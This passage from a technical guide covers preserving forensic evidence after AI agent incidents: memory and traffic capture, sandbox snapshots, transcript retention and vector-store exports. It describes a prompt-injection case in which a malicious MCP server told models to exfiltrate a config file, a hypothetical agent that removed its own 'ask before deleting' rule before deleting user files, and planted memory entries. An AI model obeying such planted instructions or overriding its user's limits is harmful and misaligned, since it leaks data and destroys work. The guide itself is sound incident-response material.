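The failed search lowers the probability that the agent made the call from 50% to 25%, which is far from ruling it out. If the agent had worked for several more hours, memory would probably hold fewer calls, and failing to find one would be even weaker evidence that the agent never made it.

#### The planted instruction that disappeared

Satter and colleagues also staged an attack on Cursor, an AI code editor. Their malicious weather server answered normally three times, then hid an instruction in its fourth answer to find a file named `mcp.json` in the user's workspace and send its contents back inside another weather request. The attack worked consistently with two of the four models tested, Composer 1 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT 5.2 Low and Sonnet 4.5 refused the instruction but did not directly warn the user.

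MCPRecon recovered the outgoing request, with the stolen data in the field meant for a country name. It did not recover the server's answer containing the instruction, and a manual search of the memory image found no copy either. An investigator with only this image could show that data had left and name the tool involved, but could not show why the model had sent it. A saved transcript would probably have contained the server's answer.

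#### No timestamps and a small test

MCP does not require messages to include a timestamp. Many programs number their requests sequentially, which shows their order, but JSON-RPC doesn't require that either. The investigator can still place a call between the start of the process, which the operating system records, and the time the memory image was taken. If the call reached an outside service, that service's log may give the exact time.

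Satter and colleagues describe their evaluation as intentionally small. They captured memory right after the prompts, so the tests do not measure how quickly messages disappear over hours. They also used virtual machine snapshots, which should avoid the inconsistencies that Oliveri and Balzarotti measured when a tool copies memory from a running system. Recovery from an ordinary laptop could therefore be worse.

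### AutoGen after a forced quit

An earlier study, *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024), examined what could be recovered from memory when an agent framework saved no conversation. The version of AutoGen it tested had dropped an older logging function. On a Windows 10 virtual machine, the researchers had two agents work together on three tasks, such as writing a program to count prime numbers. After three messages, the researchers force-quit the script and took a snapshot.

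The disk showed when AutoGen was installed and held the script with the user's first prompt. The network capture showed connections to the provider, but encryption hid their contents. Some of the model's responses were in memory, but which ones varied from task to task. Walker and colleagues concluded that memory was the best source for linking an output to a particular machine, but that the link would still be difficult to make.

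Force-quitting may explain part of the inconsistency. Once the script ended, Windows was free to reuse its memory, whereas the MCPRecon images were probably taken while the clients were still running. AutoGen has changed since 2024, so the study's details no longer apply to current versions. But when a framework's logging is turned off, killing the process before capturing memory may still leave only fragments.

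### Recording tool traffic as it passes

A responder can also record messages as they travel between programs. Recording captures only messages sent after it starts, so it helps when the agent must keep running for a while or when someone set it up before the incident. A responder who arrives after the harmful call should copy the process memory first, because it may still contain that call.

The method depends on how the harness reaches the server:

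- With a local pipe, the messages never touch the network, so a network capture misses them. On Linux, an administrator can attach `strace` to the running process and record what it reads and writes. By default, `strace` cuts long text short, so the responder has to raise the limit.
- With HTTP on the same machine, a capture of the machine's internal network interface usually records readable text.
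- With a remote server over HTTPS, a capture shows the addresses, times and sizes but not the contents. The harness's memory may hold the encryption keys for connections that are still open, and with those keys an investigator can sometimes decrypt a capture that includes the start of the connection. The responder should therefore save the capture and the memory copy together.

Operators who want a dependable record can run a small logging program between the harness and each MCP server. It can save every message and add the missing timestamps. The log may contain passwords and personal data, so it needs the same access restrictions as the gateway log of model requests.

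## Freezing and copying a sandbox before it is destroyed

If an agent worked through its built-in shell, the best evidence of what it did may be the files it wrote and downloaded in its sandbox. Most hosts delete sandboxes automatically, so how long a responder has to copy one depends largely on the host's settings. An idle container in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* loses its contents after 20 minutes, while one in Anthropic's similar *Code execution tool* can last 30 days.

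### What disappears, and when

A sandbox starts from an image, a read-only package containing an operating system, programs and libraries. The host's software puts an empty writable layer on top. When the agent changes a file from the image, the software copies the file into this layer and changes the copy. New files also go into this layer.

The writable layer does not include files in temporary file systems or volumes. Temporary file systems, often `/dev/shm` and sometimes `/tmp`, exist only in memory. Volumes are storage the host attaches from outside the sandbox, and an agent's working folder is often one.

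For an ordinary Docker container, the parts disappear at different times:

| Part | When the container stops | When someone removes the container |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and connections | disappear | already gone |
| Temporary in-memory files | disappear | already gone |
| Writable layer | stays on the host's disk | disappears |
| Volumes | stay | usually stay, though unnamed ones may go |
| Image | stays | stays until someone deletes it |

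Hosted services often erase a sandbox's memory and disk at the same time. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, gives each session its own microVM, a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the service terminates the microVM and clears its memory when the session ends. Anything on its disk is lost too, unless the customer set up storage outside the microVM.

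A session can end because the agent's program finishes, someone stops it, or the sandbox reaches an idle limit or maximum age, runs out of memory, or fails a health check.

### Limits and snapshots at five services

The table gives the limits in the providers' documentation as of the second half of 2026. E2B and Modal rent out sandboxes for running code that models write. Their figures come from E2B's guide to persistence and *Sandbox lifecycle*, and from Modal's *Sandboxes* and *Snapshots*. The AgentCore figures come from AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. Providers rarely date these guides, so a responder should save a copy with the evidence.

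| Service | Idle limit | Maximum lifetime | What a customer can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI containers | 20 minutes | none stated | individual files, by download |
| Anthropic containers | none; the service checkpoints the container after about 5 minutes | 30 days after creation | files, by asking the model to export them |
| E2B | none | 5 minutes by default, up to 24 hours (Pro) or 1 hour (Hobby) between pauses | memory and disk, or disk alone; a paused sandbox stays until someone kills it |
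| Modal | none unless the customer sets one | 5 minutes by default, up to 24 hours | disk, for 30 days by default; memory, for 7 days, if enabled at creation |
| AWS AgentCore | 15 minutes by default | 8 hours by default; up to 14 days on its "Instances" option | files, by shell command; optional storage outlasts the microVM |

The harness that created the sandbox may have changed these defaults. For example, Meridian Labs' software for running model evaluations in Modal sandboxes raises the five-minute limit to 24 hours. The responder should look for the real limit in the harness's settings.

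#### Buying time at each service

Any operation on an OpenAI container restarts its 20-minute expiry timer, even a request for the container's details. The record of the code call that used the container includes its ID. A script that requests the details every few minutes should keep the container from expiring while someone downloads the files. This may not work indefinitely, because a user on OpenAI's forum reported in *"Container is expired" error in OpenAI Responses API Stream* that active containers still expired, possibly after about 24 hours.

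Anthropic allows the most time, but its container returns only the files that a command leaves in a particular output directory. To get anything else, the customer sends a request with the container's ID and asks the model to copy the file there, so the model under investigation collects the evidence. The responder can reduce the risk to the evidence by starting a new conversation, asking for a single command that packs the folder into an archive and prints the archive's hash, and saving the exact request. The `expires_at` time in the response is a shorter rolling value, so it doesn't show when the 30 days end.

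On AgentCore, each call to a session restarts the idle countdown, but nothing restarts the maximum lifetime, which is counted from the microVM's creation. An ordinary call runs the agent again, but AWS also offers a call that runs a shell command with the same files and environment as the agent. A responder can use it to archive files without producing new model output.

Raising AgentCore's limits to save a session during an incident could erase files that would have outlasted the session. Those files are in AgentCore's optional session storage, which holds up to 1 GB per session and lasts for 14 idle days, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (March 2026). AWS also documents that a version update resets this storage, and changing the limits means updating the runtime, which may count as a new version. Deploying a corrected agent could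 also erase the files.

A Modal sandbox with an idle limit counts as active while a command is running in it, so a long `sleep` command would keep it open. But Modal can't take a memory snapshot while such a command is running, so the responder has to end the `sleep` first.

The choice of service also affects whether a customer can reach the sandbox. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (August 2026) reported that AgentCore can now run agents on EC2 machines in the customer's own account. AWS still manages those machines, so a customer should find out before an incident whether they can copy the disks.

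### Capture methods and what they miss

| Method | What it saves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | nothing; it only stops changes | everything, if the container then stops |
| Copy files out | the chosen files | memory, deleted files, anything not chosen |
| Export | the container's whole file system | memory, in-memory files, volumes |
| Commit | the writable layer, as a new image | memory, in-memory files, volumes |
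| Checkpoint | process memory, open files, connections, changed files | volumes, other containers |
| Virtual machine snapshot | all the machine's memory, and usually its disk | attached network storage, anything outside the machine |

#### Pausing and copying files

The `docker pause` command may trigger a restart, for the reasons given earlier. Docker won't start a new command in a paused container, so the responder has to work from the host. On Linux, an administrator can read a paused container's files, including the in-memory ones, through the host's `/proc/<process number>/root` directory.

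`docker cp` copies files out of a running or stopped container but can't copy from temporary in-memory file systems. Before copying, the responder can run `docker diff`, which lists every file the container has added, changed or deleted since it started. This list is useful evidence by itself, and it often has only a few dozen entries in a sandbox with tens of thousands of files.

#### Exporting and committing

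`docker commit` is usually a better way to copy a container's file system than `docker export`. It saves the writable layer as a new image on top of the old one, which keeps the agent's changes separate and preserves the markers for deleted image files. `docker export` mixes image files and changed files in a single archive. `docker commit` also pauses the container by default while it works, whereas files can change during an export.

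Neither command copies volumes. If a volume is mounted over a folder that also exists in the image, an export includes the image's version, which is usually empty. A responder who exports a container whose working folder is a volume could wrongly conclude that the agent wrote nothing. `docker inspect` lists the volumes, and the responder has to copy each one separately.

Files that the agent created and then deleted don't appear in either copy. If the responder controls the host, an image of its disk may still contain them.

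#### Checkpointing a container in Kubernetes

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that freezes a group of processes and writes their memory, open files and connections to disk. Kubernetes has used it for forensic container checkpointing since version 1.25. The feature was in alpha, the first stage, when Kubernetes (2022) described how to use it. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* lists it as beta since version 1.30 and on by default. The design document, *KEP-2008*, says it can leave beta only once both main container runtimes, CRI-O and containerd, support it.

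The capture has four steps:

1. An administrator sends a request to the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on each machine, naming the namespace, the pod (a group of containers that run together) and the container.
2. The kubelet passes the request to the container runtime, which freezes the container's processes and writes their memory to disk.
3. The runtime adds the files that have changed since the image and stores everything in one archive, by default under `/var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints`.
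4. The container carries on running, and its programs have no sign that anyone copied them.

The administrator then moves the archive to another machine, where CRIU's companion tool `checkpointctl` can list the saved memory, sockets and open files, or another container engine can restore the container for study.

The request normally has to come from the machine itself, so someone with ordinary access to the cluster can't make it. It times out after two minutes unless the administrator sets a longer limit. The archive isn't compressed, so a container using 6 GiB of memory produces a file of more than 6 GiB. Too many archives can fill the disk and make Kubernetes mark the machine as unhealthy. Kubernetes may then move containers elsewhere and destroy the evidence. The responder should copy each archive off the machine and then delete it there.

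Containers that use a GPU usually can't be checkpointed unless the GPU is made by AMD. Kubernetes' designers expect checkpointing to either always work or never work on a given setup, so one test before an incident should show whether it works. A failed attempt doesn't harm the running container, so checkpointing is worth trying during an incident even if it hasn't been tested.

Each checkpoint covers one container. If the agent and its MCP server run in separate containers of the same pod, the responder has to checkpoint both, and the copies will come from slightly different moments.

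Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026) proposes checkpoints of whole pods, with a first alpha planned for version 1.37. Kubernetes would freeze the pod's containers together and suspend health checks during the copy so that they could not trigger a restart. The feature is meant to start slow programs faster and recover long jobs, not to investigate incidents, and the first version leaves out volumes and shared memory. According to the proposal, short-lived processes, such as a person's open shell in the container, can make a checkpoint fail, so responders should close their own shells before requesting one.

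#### Snapshots of virtual machines

A hypervisor can pause a virtual machine, copy its memory and resume it. Because the machine is paused during the copy, the image doesn't have the inconsistencies that Oliveri and Balzarotti measured on running systems. This method also needs no tools inside the sandbox, where the agent could have altered them.

Customers of a hosted service can use only the functions it offers. E2B has the most convenient one, a snapshot that copies memory and disk while the original sandbox keeps running. Its pause function saves the same data but stops the sandbox. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes a mode of both functions that saves the disk but discards memory and running processes. A responder who finds a paused sandbox should check whether the pause saved memory.

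Modal's memory snapshots have more restrictions. They are experimental, the customer must have enabled them when creating the sandbox, and taking one ends the sandbox and closes its network connections. Modal also can't take one while a command started from outside the sandbox is running. Harnesses often start the agent's work with such commands, so the snapshot may be unavailable until the harmful command ends. Modal's disk snapshot doesn't end the sandbox, so a responder should take it first and set it never to expire. The responder should then copy any volumes and try the memory snapshot last.

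Restoring a full snapshot or checkpoint resumes the agent's programs, with any tokens they held in memory. If those tokens still work, the copy could continue the harmful task. The responder should first revoke the credentials, then restore the copy only on an isolated machine without network access.

### The order within one sandbox

On a host that the responder controls, the order within a sandbox follows from what disappears first:

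1. **Processes and connections.** List the running programs, the commands that started them and the open connections, using the host's own tools. Then take a checkpoint or copy the memory of the processes that matter.
2. **In-memory files.** Find out which directories exist only in memory and copy them before anything stops the container.
3. **The writable layer.** Save the list of changed files, then commit the container.
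4. **Volumes.** Copy each one separately. If other programs write to a volume, copy it sooner.
5. **The image reference.** Record the image's digest, a hash of its exact contents. A tag such as `latest` isn't enough, because someone can move it to a different image.

When a hosted service deletes the whole sandbox at once, the first three items and often the reference share a deadline. With equal deadlines, the Moore-Hodgson procedure reduces to taking the quickest capture first. The process list and the digest each take seconds, so they come first, followed by small files. If the service can save memory and disk in one operation, that should usually come before everything except extending the deadline.

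### Will the snapshot finish in time?

E2B shuts down a sandbox after five minutes unless the application sets a longer timeout. It suggests that applications extend the timeout whenever the user does something, and in an application that does this, the timeout works as an idle limit. Pausing takes about four seconds per GiB of memory, so for a sandbox with *M* GiB and a deadline *d*, the latest safe start is

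*d* − 4*M* seconds

Suppose the user's last message arrives at 14:00:00, which sets the deadline at 14:05:00. Someone reports the problem at 14:03:30, and the responder needs 45 seconds to find the sandbox's ID. They start the pause at 14:04:15, 45 seconds before the deadline.

| Memory | Time to pause | Finishes at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GiB | 8 seconds | 14:04:23 | saved |
| 8 GiB | 32 seconds | 14:04:47 | saved, with 13 seconds to spare |
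| 16 GiB | 64 seconds | 14:05:19 | 19 seconds too late |

The responder can pause a sandbox of up to about 11 GiB in 45 seconds. This assumes, to be safe, that the timeout can interrupt a pause already under way.

The calculation also assumes that the pause starts immediately. E2B can reject a pause while it is finishing an earlier snapshot of the same sandbox. The sandbox keeps running, and the responder should try again after a short wait. With 8 GiB, waiting more than 13 seconds would lose the sandbox.

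Extending the timeout first avoids the problem, since it takes a single request. But E2B's `setTimeout` function counts the new limit from the moment of the call, so setting 30 seconds when four minutes remain shortens the sandbox's life. Reconnecting with a chosen timeout is safer because it can only lengthen the remaining time.

### Signs of a failed capture

The most misleading failure is copying the wrong sandbox. If a session has ended, the next call with the same AgentCore session ID starts a new microVM. The responder may find an almost empty disk and suspect that the agent deleted evidence. Vercel, another sandbox provider, also keeps a sandbox's name while replacing its virtual machine, so the same name can refer to several machines in one day. Each new Vercel machine starts from the most recently saved state, which may look plausible but be hours old.

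Container names have the same problem. Kubernetes restarts a failed container under its old name, and some kinds of pod return with the same name after someone deletes them. Identifiers, start times and restart counts are better evidence than names. A capture is suspect if:

- the container or its main process started after the incident
- the restart count is above zero, or the container's ID differs from the one in earlier logs
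- `docker diff` shows almost no changes, although the transcript records file edits
- the system's uptime is shorter than the session
- the checkpoint file is much smaller than the memory the container was using

Just after a container restarts, `kubectl logs --previous` may still print the previous container's output, and Docker or Kubernetes may keep the stopped container for a while. The responder should copy both the output and the stopped container before doing anything else.

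A snapshot can be incomplete or expired and still look usable. If E2B automatically pauses a sandbox at its timeout and can't save the memory after about two minutes of trying, it saves only the disk. The event log then records `pause_mode` as `filesystem`, and the sandbox reboots when someone resumes it. Modal accepts the ID of an expired disk snapshot and may not report an error until someone first uses the sandbox made from it. Because having an ID doesn't prove that the evidence still exists, the responder should open a file from the snapshot, in isolation, on the day they take it.

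In Kubernetes, a 404 reply to a checkpoint request means that the feature is off or the container doesn't exist, while a 500 usually means the runtime can't make the checkpoint. The responder should save these replies as a record of why there is no memory copy.

### What remains after deletion

The service may still have a record of when the sandbox started and ended. OpenAI keeps an expired container's metadata, which includes its creation time, status and expiry rule, according to OpenAI's *Containers*. Modal's dashboard and exit codes help explain why a sandbox stopped. Code 137 means that something forcibly killed it, possibly a person, a script or a memory shortage. On Kubernetes, cluster events can show a failed health check or an eviction, but by default Kubernetes deletes them after an hour, so a late responder should export them first.

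Network logs are often the next best source. A firewall, proxy or cloud network log may show which addresses the sandbox contacted, when, and how much data it sent. Many sandboxes can share one outgoing address, so the responder needs the sandbox's start and end times to separate its traffic from the rest. These logs rarely include the contents of the traffic, because it is usually encrypted. AgentCore's browser tool can be an exception. Its recordings include network traffic and console logs and go to a storage bucket the customer chooses, according to AWS's *Session management*, a guide to the preview version.

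The image shows the agent's software and default settings, but not what the agent did. A responder has to find the image that was in use when the session began. On AgentCore, a running session keeps the code that was current when its microVM started, so a session that misbehaved after a new release may have been running the old version.

A responder who has the right image and a transcript can sometimes rebuild the missing files. They start a clean sandbox from the image, with no network and no live credentials, and run the agent's recorded commands in order. Edits and simple scripts usually give the same result. Commands that downloaded something, used the current time or called another service may not, so the responder should label the rebuilt files as reconstructions.

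Some original files may also exist outside the sandbox. Volumes and AgentCore's session storage can outlast it. Files that Anthropic's container returned through the Files API stay there until someone deletes them. The agent may have pushed code to a repository, attached a report to an email or uploaded data to a server. Those copies often carry timestamps from a system the agent didn't control.

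One setting can make much of this work unnecessary. Modal's *Sandbox Exit Snapshots* describes an option that saves the disk whenever a sandbox ends, even after a crash or timeout, and keeps the copy for 30 days. The operator has to turn it on when creating the sandbox, and it doesn't save memory, mounted directories or companion containers. But a responder who arrives a week later would still have the agent's working files if they were on the sandbox's own disk.

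## Copying transcripts, scratchpad files and vector-store memory

Once a responder has access to the agent's disk or a saved copy of its sandbox, most of the remaining evidence is in ordinary files and databases. The 2002 rule ranks disk fourth of seven, well below memory, but an agent's files change more than that ranking suggests. The agent rewrites its notes, the harness compresses and trims its records, and cleanup routines delete old records, often when a program starts. The responder should therefore copy these files before restarting anything or opening an old conversation in the harness.

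### How Gruber and Hilgert studied OpenClaw

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 on a Debian 13 virtual machine. They first read the source code to learn where the program might store data. Then they performed actions such as setting up the assistant, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and starting subagents (helper agents that the main agent launches for a subtask). They took an image of the disk after each action.

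A script compared each image with the one before it and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. The researchers filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files, and checked the contents against what they had typed.

This method shows which action changed which file, but it misses files that the program creates and deletes within one action. Gruber and Hilgert did not test how well the evidence persists over long periods, so the lifetimes they give probably come from the source code.

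| Location | Contents |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` and its `.bak` copies | current and earlier settings, including the model, channels and permissions |
| `workspace/*.md` | the agent's persona, the user's profile, curated memory |
| `workspace/memory/` | one file of notes per day |
| `memory/<agent>.sqlite` | a vector store built from the memory files |
| `agents/<agent>/sessions/sessions.json` | an index that links conversations to transcripts |
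| `agents/<agent>/sessions/*.jsonl` | the transcripts |
| `media/inbound/` | files the user sent |
| `cron/` | scheduled tasks and records of their runs |
| `subagents/runs.json` | a register of subagents |
| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | runtime logs |

Everything except the last row is in a hidden folder named `.openclaw` in the user's home directory. A responder who copies only that folder will miss the logs.

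The `.bak` files help show what the agent could do at the time of the incident. Each copy contains the date of its last change, so the best match is the newest copy dated before the incident. If the copies date from 1, 9 and 20 March and the incident happened on 15 March, the responder should read the 9 March copy.

### What deletes OpenClaw's records

The version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert tested deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts. It does the same whenever someone changes the logging configuration, so increasing the level of detail to catch the next incident can also destroy evidence. On Debian 13, which keeps `/tmp` in memory by default, a reboot can erase logs of any age stored there.

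The logs are worth copying early even when the transcript looks complete. Logs and transcripts record tool calls with the same identifiers, so a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert released a tool that makes this comparison. Once the log is gone, such an edit is much harder to detect.

Entries in the subagent register can disappear even sooner. By default, OpenClaw deletes an entry 60 minutes after creating it, but it can also be set to delete the entry as soon as the subagent finishes. Under the default, if a subagent runs for 50 minutes, its entry remains for only ten minutes after it finishes.

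The responder can usually recover the main facts about a subagent from transcripts. The parent's transcript records the call that started the subagent, including its task and session identifier, and the subagent's own transcript often stays on disk. In the subagent's transcript, the task appears as a message from the user, although the parent agent wrote it, so a responder could wrongly blame a person for the instruction.

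When a conversation is deleted in this version, OpenClaw keeps the transcript but adds `.deleted` and the time to its filename and drops it from the index. The new name still contains `.jsonl` but no longer ends in it, so a search for names ending in `.jsonl` will miss the file.

### OpenClaw's move to a database

Newer versions of OpenClaw keep sessions and transcripts in one SQLite database per agent. SQLite, a database engine, stores each database in a single main file. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* gives the location as `agents/<agent>/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite`, inside the same hidden folder. The file also holds memory indexes and login state, so a copy needs the same protection as a password file. After an upgrade, old transcripts may be in a folder named `session-sqlite-import-archive`.

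The retention rules are more complicated than in February. According to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, the default settings include:

- After 30 days without activity, the program archives ordinary conversations but deletes the sessions of subagents and other automated work.
- Sessions from isolated scheduled tasks last 24 hours, though the program may leave a compressed archive of the transcript.
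- Deleting a conversation produces a compressed archive with no age limit.
- Each agent has a disk budget of 10 GB. When the store exceeds it, cleanup first reclaims unused database space and then removes the oldest archives of deleted or reset conversations.

Under these rules, a deliberately deleted conversation disappears before one that nobody touched. A busy agent can push out the deleted conversation just by producing more text. Records of unattended work have the shortest fixed lifetime, though a responder may need them most because no person was watching.

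The program rechecks the age limits every 30 minutes while it has the database open, so cleanup can run without any new activity. The command `openclaw sessions cleanup --dry-run` shows what the session limit would remove. The same command with `--enforce` applies the limits, so a responder should not run it. An operator may also have moved older transcripts to compressed files in a folder named `cold`. The program's text search skips this folder, and the responder has to copy it too.

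OpenClaw keeps incognito conversation history in its running process and never writes it to disk, so a responder can get it only from that process's memory, as described earlier.

### Transcripts in Claude Code and Codex

| | OpenClaw, current version | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | SQLite database for each agent | `~/.claude/projects/` | `~/.codex/sessions/`, by date |
| Default lifetime | 30 days of inactivity, then archived, or deleted if automated | 30 days | sessions accumulate; users archive them by command |
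| How to prevent saving | incognito conversations | an environment variable or command-line option | the `--ephemeral` option |

#### Claude Code

Claude Code writes each session to a plain text file. Anthropic says anything that passes through a tool ends up there, including file contents, command output and any password that a command prints. The transcript can also include the system prompt, the tool definitions and the instruction files that Claude Code loaded. When it does, the responder has the parts of the context window that most harnesses leave out of their transcripts.

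Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. The deletion runs during a session, so opening the program to look for a five-week-old conversation could erase it. Willison (2025) criticised this default and recommended setting the period to 99,999 days. A responder can do the same after copying the settings file, provided the organisation's managed settings don't override it.

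Recent versions keep sessions from the Claude Desktop app regardless of age by default, and the sweep pauses if a faulty settings file leaves the retention period unclear. An operator may also have mirrored transcripts to a database or cloud storage, as Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage* describes, and that copy may survive after the machine that ran the agent is gone.

If someone has already run `claude purge`, the responder should look for files ending in `.heapsnapshot`. The `/heapdump` command saves the program's memory, including the full conversation, to these files, and neither the purge nor the 30-day sweep removes them.

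Anthropic's servers are another possible source, but only for a limited time. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default, though some organisations have arranged for it to keep none. It keeps individual users' data for 30 days, or for five years if they allow Anthropic to use it to improve its models.

#### Codex

Codex names each transcript after the session's start time and identifier (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Rollout Files*). The time is in UTC, so a session that began late in the evening in New York will be in the next day's folder.

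Codex compresses transcripts in the background, so a search has to cover `.zst` files as well as `.jsonl` files. Resuming a session decompresses its transcript, which changes the evidence. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (2026) reports that Codex saves only essential events by default, such as messages and the ends of turns. An extended mode adds diagnostic events for finished commands and MCP calls, but cuts long command output to 10,000 bytes. A responder who needs a command's exact output should check whether the record is complete.

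Automated pipelines that run Codex produce transcripts quickly, and Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session Archiving* (2026) recommends archiving each session at the end of a run. Archived sessions remain available, so the responder should check the archive before concluding that a transcript is missing. If the pipeline ran on a temporary machine, the archive may have disappeared with it.

lin-guanguo's *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure* documents that Codex can also keep a separate file, `history.jsonl`, with the full text of every user message, the session's identifier and the time. If the file contains messages from a session with no transcript, the transcript is missing or Codex never saved one. An operator can set a maximum size for the history file. Since a change titled *Trim history.jsonl when history.max_bytes is set*, Codex enforces that limit by dropping the oldest lines when it adds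 a new one, so typing a single prompt can erase an old one.

### Scratchpad files

Agents often overwrite their working files, and an ordinary file system keeps only the latest version. The plan that led an agent to delete a folder may have been replaced with "cleanup finished" by the time anyone reads the file.

The operating system can also delete some of these files. Claude Code gives some sessions a scratchpad folder in the system's temporary directory. Anthropic says files in this folder last as long as the session's transcript, but the operating system may remove them earlier, for example when the machine restarts. If the folder is still there, the responder should copy it before the transcript, which usually lasts longer.

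#### Recovering earlier versions

Gruber and Hilgert point out that earlier versions of a file often survive in the transcript, which records the agent's read, write and edit calls. A write call contains the complete new file, an edit call contains the old and new text, and the result of a read call shows what the file contained at that moment.

Suppose an agent kept a file named `plan.md` and later deleted files that its user wanted to keep:

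| Time | Entry in the transcript | Text of `plan.md` |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | write | Ask before deleting. Keep files from the last 30 days. |
| 10:15 | edit | Delete without asking. Keep files from the last 30 days. |
| 10:24 | read | Delete without asking. Keep files from the last 3 days. |
| 10:31 | shell command that deletes files | unchanged, as far as the transcript shows |
| 10:40 | write | Cleanup finished. |

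The disk holds only the version from 10:40. The transcript contains the other versions and shows that the agent itself removed the instruction to ask.

The investigator applies the entries in order and checks each read against the text rebuilt so far. They skip any edit that returned an error, since it changed nothing, and note when a read covered only part of the file.

#### Changes made outside the agent's file tools

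In the example, "30 days" became "3 days" between 10:15 and 10:24, and no write or edit call explains the change. The investigator would check the shell commands from those nine minutes, then the subagents' transcripts, and then ask whether a person edited the file. If the agent had not read the file again at 10:24, the rebuilt version would still contain "30 days", and nothing would show the error.

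Old versions of a file are hardest to recover from transcripts when the harness inserts the file into the context, because the agent may never need to read it with a tool. OpenClaw inserts its curated memory file, `MEMORY.md`, this way. It instructs the agent to read the two most recent daily notes at the start of each session, so the transcripts should contain old versions of those notes but may contain none of `MEMORY.md`.

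Claude Code also keeps file snapshots linked to the user's prompts. Anthropic says the program keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent prompts in a session, plus the first snapshot of each file, and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The first snapshot may be the only copy of a file as it was before the agent changed it.

The snapshots cover only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. They normally miss changes made by shell commands, subagents and people, so they miss most of what the transcript misses. The responder should copy the snapshot files directly, because restoring code from the `/rewind` menu overwrites the current versions. Version control, backups and synchronised cloud folders are better places to look for changes made by people.

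#### Memory files that change after the incident

Codex has an optional feature that summarises old conversations into memory files. It does this in the background once a conversation has been idle for a while, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. If a responder leaves Codex running for other work, it could turn the incident into a memory and consolidate it with older ones. The files in `~/.codex/memories/` might then describe events that happened after the agent's harmful action. Codex also removes secrets from these summaries, so they are a poor substitute for the transcript.

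### How a vector store changes

A vector store is harder to copy well than a folder of notes because its entries depend on other software. Here are the usual operations:

1. **Write.** Software splits a text into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The store saves the passage, the vector and metadata such as the source and date, and adds the vector to an index that speeds up searches.
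2. **Search.** The same embedding model converts the agent's query into a vector. The store returns the closest entries, up to a set number *k*.
3. **Update.** The software changes the text and computes a new vector, or writes a new entry and removes the old one.
4. **Merge.** The software combines entries that it treats as duplicates.
5. **Delete or expire.** A user, the agent or a scheduled job removes an entry.

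Memory products carry out these steps differently. Munirathinam's *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for the steps and describes how existing products differ. For example, mem0 uses a language model to help remove duplicates. Cognee assigns identifiers that it doesn't reveal to the program adding the data, so that program can't delete individual records afterwards. In the *memorywire* format, deleting an entry only hides it unless the request specifies permanent deletion.

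Agent memories in the search engine OpenSearch accumulate indefinitely by default, according to its *Agentic memory retention*. An experimental feature in version 3.8 can delete them by age or number. OpenSearch also deletes an agent's working memory once its parent session is gone, so removing an old session can remove evidence.

#### Why deleted entries can remain

Many indexes link each vector to its neighbours, and searches follow those links. Removing a vector immediately could break a path that other searches need, so the software often marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results. The data stays until a later job cleans or rebuilds the index.

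Deleted text can remain in the database. PostgreSQL, which many teams use as a vector store, keeps deleted rows until a process called vacuum clears them. SQLite usually leaves deleted data in free pages until it needs the space, although some installations overwrite it immediately.

An export through the vector store's normal interface contains only the live entries, while a copy of its files may include deleted ones. The responder should take both if possible, starting with the files, and postpone any job that vacuums, compacts or reindexes the store.

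#### Why a copy shows one instant

A copy of a vector store shows its contents when the responder made the copy, which may be days after the agent searched the store. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend saving a versioned snapshot with a hash and timestamp, and recording every later transfer. The investigator can use creation dates in the metadata to exclude entries created after the incident, but can't use them to recover entries that have since disappeared or the earlier wording of entries that have changed.

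Finding an entry in the store also doesn't prove that the agent received it, which only a transcript or search log can show. Zhang and colleagues tested how much shared project history reached every task that needed it on the first search. The best of three memory products delivered 79% and the worst 58%.

### What to export from a vector store

The responder should first stop the jobs that write to the store, including document imports, merges and expiry. They should then save these items together:

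- the text and identifier of every entry, including hidden ones if the store allows it
- the vectors
- the metadata, such as source, creation time, confidence, and the user or agent that each entry belongs to
- the embedding model's name and version, and the rules for splitting text into passages
- the retrieval settings, including *k*, filters, the measure of similarity and any step that reorders results
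- the logs of writes, merges, deletions and searches

The vectors are worth copying along with the text, because the provider may have changed or withdrawn the embedding model, and vectors recomputed with a different model could put the entries in a different order. Ten thousand entries with 1,536 numbers each, at four bytes per number, take up only about 61 MB.

The search settings can determine which entry reaches the agent. Munirathinam's format supports searching several stores and combining the results in different ways. Its default method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives an entry 1/(60 + *r*) points for each store in which it ranks *r*th and adds up the points, without using the similarity scores. Another method uses the entry's highest similarity score from any store.

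Suppose a planted entry ranks first in one store with a score of 0.95 and doesn't appear in the other. A genuine entry ranks third in both, with scores of 0.70 and 0.72.

| Entry | Reciprocal rank fusion | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 1/61 = 0.016 | 0.95 |
| Genuine | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.032 | 0.72 |

If the agent receives only the top result, the first method gives it the genuine entry and the second gives it the planted one. Munirathinam found a similar effect in a small test where one store returned planted entries at the top of its results. Reciprocal rank fusion still put every correct entry in the top five, but using the highest score found only half of them once there were five or more planted entries.

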